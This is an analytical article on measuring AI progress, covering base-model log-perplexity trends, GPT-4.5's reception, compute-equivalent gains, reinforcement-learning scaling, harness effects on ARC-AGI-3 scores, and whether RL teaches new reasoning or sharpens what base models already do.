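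Small differences in log-perplexity compound over a passage. On the chart, the value falls from 0.913 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a difference of 0.152. Since log-perplexity is an average of logarithms, this difference multiplies the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by *e* to the power of 0.152, or about 1.16, raising it from 0.40 to 0.47. Over 100 tokens, the gains multiply to *e* to the power of 15.2, so GPT-6.2 Astra's base assigns the same passage about four million times the probability that GPT-4's does, if both use the same tokenizer.

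The larger number is correct but easy to misread, because the probability of any particular 100-token passage is tiny for both models and a program can be right without matching the original word for word. The average also doesn't show where the improvement occurred. If a model gave one token in ten a probability 4.6 times higher and did no better on the other nine, its log-perplexity would fall by the same 0.152. Those tokens might be the ones that require a programmer to understand the problem, or just the names of internal functions.

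Most of the fall is recent. Excluding the internal model from the fit, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate a rate of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the faster rate and in nearly three years at the slower one.

Any such extrapolation depends on what caused the acceleration. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though he says AI has made meaningful design contributions to the latest models. gw likewise points to the two years of research behind Spud, and to computing capacity that OpenAI had not been able to exploit before. If that's right, some of the 2026 pace comes from a backlog of research and unused capacity, and progress could slow when that runs out. Pachocki thinks progress could instead speed up, because a better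 base model may be better at finding improvements to pre-training. He considers an "avalanche" of such improvements conceivable as soon as 2027.

Raschka would like to see the same values plotted against training compute. A plot against dates can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

### Does lower loss bring new abilities?

Lower loss plausibly reflects greater capability. A model can learn spelling, grammar and common phrases early in training. Once those gains run out, it can reduce its loss further only by learning harder regularities, such as what a function is supposed to return or which step would complete a proof. Kaplan, whose company competes with OpenAI, also considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

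But OpenAI's series shows only a correlation over time. thezvi accepts that the mathematical results came with the lower log-perplexity, but asks how much of the relationship is due to everything improving at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also added reinforcement learning for reasoning, better tools and much longer thinking. In the middle of the chart, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, log-perplexity hardly changed yet the products became far more capable, so OpenAI made most of that progress after pre-training.

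A cleaner test would apply the same post-training to a weaker and a stronger base model. DeepSeek did something like this when it compared V3.1-Terminus with the experimental V3.2, but the two base models were about equally good, so the comparison is little help in measuring what a better base adds.

The link between particular values and particular abilities is weaker still. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He matched them up afterwards, and with only 13 models it's hard to tell a sudden jump from gradual improvement. If a problem takes 50 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 36% of the time. The ability would seem to have appeared suddenly to a mathematician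 who tried only the first and last of these models, even though accuracy per step had improved gradually.

Another reason scores on specific tests are harder to predict than loss is that they can also depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question, a model may raise the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3 but still choose a wrong answer because it has raised that answer's probability to 0.4. The model now predicts the correct text better, but its score hasn't changed.

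Equal falls in loss also don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. So if loss falls seven times as fast, ability could be growing more or less than seven times as fast.

Pachocki names four limits of the measure himself:

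- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their values are hard to compare.
- Log-perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances made after pre-training, including chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest value that a model could reach.

The chart's meaning depends heavily on E, the floor below which no model can reduce the loss. Its value for OpenAI's code is unknown, and Chinchilla's value doesn't carry over, because code is more predictable than ordinary web text. The fall from 0.913 to 0.761 removed 49% of the removable loss if the floor is 0.6, but 25% if it is 0.3. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the first would be equivalent to about 40 times more compute and the second to about 5 times more. Those exponents may not hold for code or for modern networks, but the example shows that the raw difference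 alone is a poor measure of the advance. Pachocki adds that near the floor, smaller improvements in log-perplexity would correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

At the extreme, many important abilities could depend on the last small reduction in loss just above the floor. A developer would then need an enormous test set to detect the improvement at all. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, though this probably doesn't explain the drop in 2026. Suppose the set has 100,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 (both numbers are invented). The standard error of the average is then about 0.005. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real error could be several times larger, but still well short of the 0.152 drop. An error of that size could easily hide or create a small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

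A systematic error would be harder to rule out. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artifact, and he could be right if newer training data happened to resemble OpenAI's code more closely, either because it contained more code or because its code came from the same years. The change of tokenizer after GPT-4 is a less likely cause, because OpenAI made it in 2024, about two years before the steep fall began.

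A low value also doesn't show that a model's output is true, as Google DeepMind researchers point out in coverage by PYMNTS, a business news site. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict common mistakes well.

### Microsoft's comparison

Microsoft has supplied the only direct comparison with another developer. In a statement that thezvi quotes, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is valid because both companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its data.

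Other developers don't have that access. For them Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

If a token covered four bytes on average, MAI-2's value would be 0.819 / (4 × 0.693), or about 0.30 bits per byte. Using bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but developers would still have to agree on a test set that nobody had trained on.

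Microsoft finished pre-training the model, then called MAI-Base-2, in September. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and that the run took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips. That comes to 14.6 million GPU hours.

Suleyman told employees in October that the model beat the base behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute, according to IT之家's *在 OpenAI 擅长的领域打败 OpenAI*, a Chinese report relaying Business Insider, though his later wording was more modest. He also said Microsoft needed a twelfth of the compute that DeepSeek did, without naming the DeepSeek model. He may have meant the compute needed to reach a given loss. He can't have meant the total compute used for V3, because MAI-2's run took more than five times as many GPU hours on much faster chips.

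Outsiders can't check Microsoft's claim about OpenAI, which is based on confidential information. If it is roughly right, two base models with similar log-perplexity can differ fourfold in training compute, which makes compute a poor guide to a base model's quality. The comparison is weaker evidence about the finished products, because Microsoft had not completed MAI-2's post-training when it announced the base model. MAI-2's log-perplexity on OpenAI's code would also be misleadingly low if its training data included similar code.

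According to the same report, Spud is also the model underlying GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would then share a base, contrary to one analyst's guess, which was based on a quiz on dated facts.

### The case of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the strongest evidence that a better base model is not enough on its own. OpenAI trained a much larger network than GPT-4 and got a clear improvement in log-perplexity, but the model had a lukewarm reception when it was released in February 2025. On OpenAI's chart, its base model predicts the test code about as well as the base of GPT-5.5, released 14 months later, and better than the base of GPT-5.2, which was a far more useful product.

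GPT-4.5 was already seen as a disappointment before its launch. In late 2024, The Information reported that the model, then codenamed Orion, had improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites this alongside similar press reports about Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus.

One explanation is diminishing returns. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as people commonly estimate, the corrected Chinchilla formula would predict a fall in loss of roughly 0.05 on web text. That would raise the typical probability of each correct token by about 5%. Users might have noticed little from a gain that small, even if the scaling law held perfectly.

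OpenAI's launch figures suggest something more specific. They compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its usual chat model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

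GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on all three tests. It answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini but did far worse at competition mathematics. So the larger base model did add capability, most clearly factual knowledge, but OpenAI launched it without reasoning training when reasoning models had already changed what people expected from a new release.

Cost probably made this worse. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. A model that is expensive to run is also expensive to train with reinforcement learning, because it has to write a huge number of answers during training.

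The research firm SemiAnalysis had offered a related explanation in December 2024. It claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well, but that Anthropic had kept it private and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. As Understanding AI points out, a company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a small one has little reason to sell the large one. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5, but withdrew it from its developer platform within months. If SemiAnalysis was right about Orion, some of the benefit of the larger base went into other models and did not show up in GPT-4.5's own scores.

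The training run may also have gone badly, as gw's remark about OpenAI's failure to scale up pre-training suggests. But a badly failed run would be hard to reconcile with the model's position on the chart, unless the run cost much more than it should have for the loss it reached.

Diminishing returns and missing reasoning training probably both contributed. GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the missing reasoning training mattered. Its base has about the same log-perplexity as GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI could use post-training methods that had improved for more than a year, and it sells GPT-5.5 for a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's input price and a fifth of its output price. The match in log-perplexity may even overstate the quality of GPT-5.5's base, since GPT-4.5 could still be better at predicting ordinary prose if OpenAI trained GPT-5.5's base on a larger share of code.

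## How much can post-training, longer reasoning and tools add to the same base model?

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, except for the much larger GPT-4.5, yet the company's products improved greatly. METR tracks part of that improvement with its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the overall increase.

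So a developer can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes with little improvement in how well its base model predicts code. thezvi goes further and attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. These were probably the main cause, but the comparison can't establish that. The base models may also have improved in ways that a test on OpenAI's own code would miss, such as handling long documents. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools. To separate them, OpenAI would have to give GPT-4's base model the post-training that GPT-5 received and run both models in the same harness.

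The timing offers some further support. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, though many other things happened in 2024.

GPT-5.2 came out four weeks after GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* show very uneven gains. The score on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract puzzles, rose from 17.6% to 52.9%, while the score on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, rose from 89.5% to 89.6%. Outsiders disagree about whether OpenAI had changed the base model. Even if it did, the new base was little better than GPT-4's at predicting OpenAI's code, so the jump on the puzzles is hard to attribute to lower loss.

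### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test isn't the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain on a knowledge test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To calculate it, researchers add the improvement to a model trained with compute C and measure the new score. They then estimate C′, the training compute that would have reached the same score without the improvement. The gain is C′ / C.

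They ran no experiments of their own and mostly derived lower bounds from other people's results. For example, Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20. Some of their other estimates were:

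| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software (LATS) | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 on STEM tests, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
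| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

A compute-equivalent gain applies to a particular test, whereas extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything. InstructGPT's 3,900-fold gain in the last row is so large because base models are bad at following instructions and more pre-training is a very inefficient way to fix that. It does not mean that InstructGPT was generally as capable as a base model trained with 3,900 times GPT-3's compute.

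These estimates are out of date. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so asking a current model to do so won't produce the same ninefold gain. Davidson and colleagues also didn't know how far the gains from different techniques would add up.

Epoch AI published a newer estimate, for reasoning models, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, nearly a year after OpenAI introduced the first of these models, o1. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for the GPT series, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training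 compute than the models they came from.

Part of that gain comes from changed weights and part from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the two because the same weights can run with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the two effects multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of roughly 3.2 from each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training probably comes from longer thinking too.

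### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

With a tenfold gain from reasoning training, a developer could spend much less on pre-training and still reach the same performance. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The article gives rough figures for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with only $20 million of pre-training.

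This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, but not why it didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself, which should have produced an even better model. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and a lot of specially prepared data, and that a larger model takes longer to attempt each task. OpenAI was under commercial pressure, with Anthropic ahead in coding, and did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

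Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates and cover only the final training run. It thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Developers had been increasing post-training compute very fast from a low starting point, and once it rivalled pre-training compute, further increases would cost as much as a larger pre-training run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published a figure to check this against, but its base models started to improve again in 2026.

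### How reinforcement learning scales

To plan spending on reinforcement learning, a developer needs to know what the next tenfold increase will buy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to their runs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after compute C, R₀ is its starting score and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, and the next three doublings of compute add 6.7, 5.3 and 3.6 percentage points.

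Khatri and colleagues used a method they call ScaleRL to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, then tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. They fitted a curve to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely.

Performance plateaued at different levels under different methods. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Several other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A plateau therefore depends on the combination of base model, training problems and method, so a better method may get more from the same base.

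The base model also matters. Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to a larger mixture-of-experts model, which surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling.

When a model's scores are still rising steadily, it is hard to tell whether they are far from a ceiling or about to reach it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 training steps of two runs, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When both runs were continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were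 also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

### Ord's cost argument

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning is a poor way to turn compute into ability. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In them, roughly 100 times as much thinking per question raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while roughly 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

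One reason may be that reinforcement learning gives the model so little information. In pre-training, the model learns from every token in the corpus. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. This doesn't mean its ability grows that much more slowly, because one bit about the model's own mistake may improve its ability more than many bits about the wording of a web page.

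Ord accepts that reinforcement learning had improved models for little extra compute until then, because developers started with so little of it. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both use 100, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 was still below it, with post-training compute just over 10% of pre-training compute, but ten times more post-training would have nearly doubled its total.

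Ord concludes that developers will have to rely on longer reasoning for most further gains. In his reading of the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning helped somewhat at a fixed answer length, but helped much more by enabling the model to use reasoning about 30 times as long. Developers can spread the one-off cost of training over all their users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question.

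Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to this argument. It agrees that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts and Ord had to read slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, though at far smaller scales than o1 or o3.

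Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. But GPT-5.2 may have had a different base model, so the saving may not have come from post-training. A lower price for existing abilities also does little to help a developer reach new ones.

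Ord's strongest argument is that developers can't keep multiplying a cost by ten once it makes up most of the budget, which holds whatever the exact slope. His 10,000-fold estimate is much shakier, and his claim that matching one GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning depends on it. Progress in 2026 doesn't settle whether he is right, because OpenAI was also improving its base models.

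### Gains from the harness

A developer, or even a customer, can also get more from a model after training has finished. GPT-6 Astra is an extreme case. On the day the model launched, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two scores for it on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games are turn-based, unfamiliar and come without instructions, and the scoring takes into account how many actions a player needs.

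The Standard harness treats all developers' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
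|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That's fair for this test, but the scores in the right-hand column are so close to 100% that they can't show how much extra reasoning would help on harder games.

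OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed, using about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

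OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The official harness removed that reasoning, so the higher scores after restoring it partly reflect abilities the model had already learned in training. This makes it difficult to attribute a fixed number of points to the harness, because a different model, trained to keep good notes, might gain much less from the same change.

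Comparing two models requires using the same harness for both. Many launch reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The 55-point gain over Sol comes from the new model, but the scores don't show how much is due to its base and how much to its post-training.

### What limits post-training

Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined. For example, reasoning models made little progress at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. The share of tasks that don't benefit could be larger, because benchmark designers also prefer questions with checkable answers. OpenAI and others are developing training methods for tasks that are harder to check, so reinforcement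 learning may become more useful for them.

Even in mathematics, a collection of problems becomes less useful for training as the model improves. A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, and ScaleRL permanently drops any problem the model solves at least 90% of the time. The developer therefore has to keep finding problems the model solves only sometimes, and Epoch AI mentions the supply of new training environments as a possible bottleneck.

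Gains can also be narrow. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all of its other abilities. Companies train on a far wider range of tasks, which should reduce the problem, but they still have to choose those tasks and pay for them.

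### When is a base model exhausted?

A plateau in one post-training run is weak evidence that the base model has reached its limit. The developer may have run out of suitable problems, limited the length of answers too tightly or used a poor training method. If runs with fresh problems, longer answers and several training methods all levelled off at about the same score, the base model would be the likely cause.

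A better test would be to give an old and a new base identical post-training and run both in the same harness. If the new one kept improving well past the point where the old one stalled, the old base was what limited it. If both stalled at the same score, the limit probably came from the problems or the method. The larger model in the ScaleRL experiments kept improving, but it differed from the smaller one in size and design.

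*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, using very small models trained to solve puzzles. The models were the same size and differed only in how much pre-training they had received. Those with more pre-training were still ahead after identical fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply erase the advantage of a better base, but the largest pre-training run used only about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

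In practice, a developer will replace a base before it is exhausted in this strict sense. The developer only needs to expect the next improvement to cost less with a new pre-train than with more reinforcement learning or longer answers. That point can arrive early for a heavily used product, because longer answers add to the cost of every query, while pre-training is a one-time cost. A new base therefore doesn't prove that post-training had stopped working on the old one.

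## Can reinforcement learning teach abilities the base model lacks?

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's successful attempts more probable. If the model never succeeds at a problem, there is nothing to reinforce, which suggests that RL can only work with solutions the base model already finds occasionally. Some researchers think RL does little more than make those solutions reliable, an effect they call sharpening or elicitation. Others think RL can teach a model new methods by combining skills it already has. The answer affects how much more capability a developer can get from an old base model, and whether testing a base model can predict the finished model's abilities.

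### Pass@k

Both sides rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 100, the estimate of pass@10 is 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 19.1%. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the first formula would give 18.3%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The score on a test is the average over all its problems.

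Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After RL, the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest (all these numbers are invented):

| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the RL model at 46 attempts per question. By this measure, RL has narrowed the range of problems the model can solve, but a user who asks each question once gets 30 times as many correct answers from the RL model.

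### Base models catch up

Real models behave somewhat like this example. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RL. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of these models that other groups had trained by rewarding correct final answers. The RL models were ahead on every mathematics test at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

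The curves also crossed in programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already had some post-training. The programming results are harder to dismiss than the mathematical ones, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and it has more chances to do so when it makes many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 problems despite an accuracy below 5% on each. For 24 of them, at least one solution used sound reasoning.

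In the same study, one model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while its pass@256 fell. This fall is partly because RL makes a model's answers less varied, but raising the sampling temperature to restore the variety did not close the gap with the base model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods sharpen abilities the base model already has, and that the base model limits what these methods can achieve. They have good evidence that RL models solve few problems the base model can't. They have less evidence for their stronger claim, that all the RL model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model. They tested this claim partly by measuring the probability the base model assigned to the RL model's answers, but only for two problems.

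Distillation, unlike RL, improved on the base model at every value of k. The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on R1's answers. Its results show that a network of this size can hold more reasoning ability than the base model had, although RL had not produced that ability. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would produce it.

### Matching RL without training

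If RL only sharpens the base model's probabilities, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by choosing whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power. If a base model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three possible answers, the method changes these to about 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19.

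Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's output more predictable, instead sharpens the probabilities for each token separately. If both 0.3 answers begin with the same word, that word has a probability of 0.6. At the equivalent temperature, the model would produce that word more than 80% of the time, and each time it would miss the most probable answer.

Calculating the probability of every possible answer is infeasible, so the algorithm approximates. It writes part of an answer, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version at random, with odds that depend on how probable the base model finds each version. This uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

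| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone recovered two thirds of the gain from RL, so comparisons with a base model at ordinary temperature can make RL look more powerful than it is. But Karan and Du's most striking result, a lead of nearly 60 points over RL on HumanEval, is weak evidence about RL in general. It comes from a Phi model that scored 21.3% before RL and 13.4% after, so the RL run probably went badly.

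Power sampling does much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RL to raise Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on 120 AIME mathematics competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling from the base model was no better overall than taking the most probable token at each step. The share of responses without a final answer also rose, from 12.2% to 22.4%. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the sampler and the 8,192-token limit rather than to the base model.

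Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write answers, but substituted the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain alone. The RL model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but using a fixed rule to make the base model write "Wait" cut its accuracy by more than half.

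This fits the sharpening view in one respect, since the base model could write nearly all of a good solution. But 4% of a typical answer is still about 250 tokens that the base model would not have chosen. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the RL model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. The hybrid's result suggests that RL had taught the model useful choices, but that the RL model's pass@256 understated their value because its answers had become less varied.

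### What changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how RL changes a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features people can interpret. They trained it on combined data from the base model and all its RL checkpoints, so a given feature means the same thing at every stage of training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change occurred in about ten features. The features that grew stronger mainly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, while some that responded to the content of the problem grew weaker.

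Much of the early improvement was in answer format. The share of responses with a correct answer in the required wrapper rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, largely because the model used the wrapper far more often, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's activity produced about the same effect without RL.

Du and colleagues resumed training from the apparent plateau for another 2,000 steps. Accuracy scored regardless of answer format rose from 0.300 to 0.408, a gain that formatting can't explain. They also found a small set of arithmetic features that the model needed for mathematics, but adding these to the base model recovered only a little of the gain.

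A separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it took the most probable token each time and that the RL model got right. With random sampling, the base model solved an average of 23.5% of these problems on one attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. RL had therefore corrected answers to problems that the base model could already solve fairly often.

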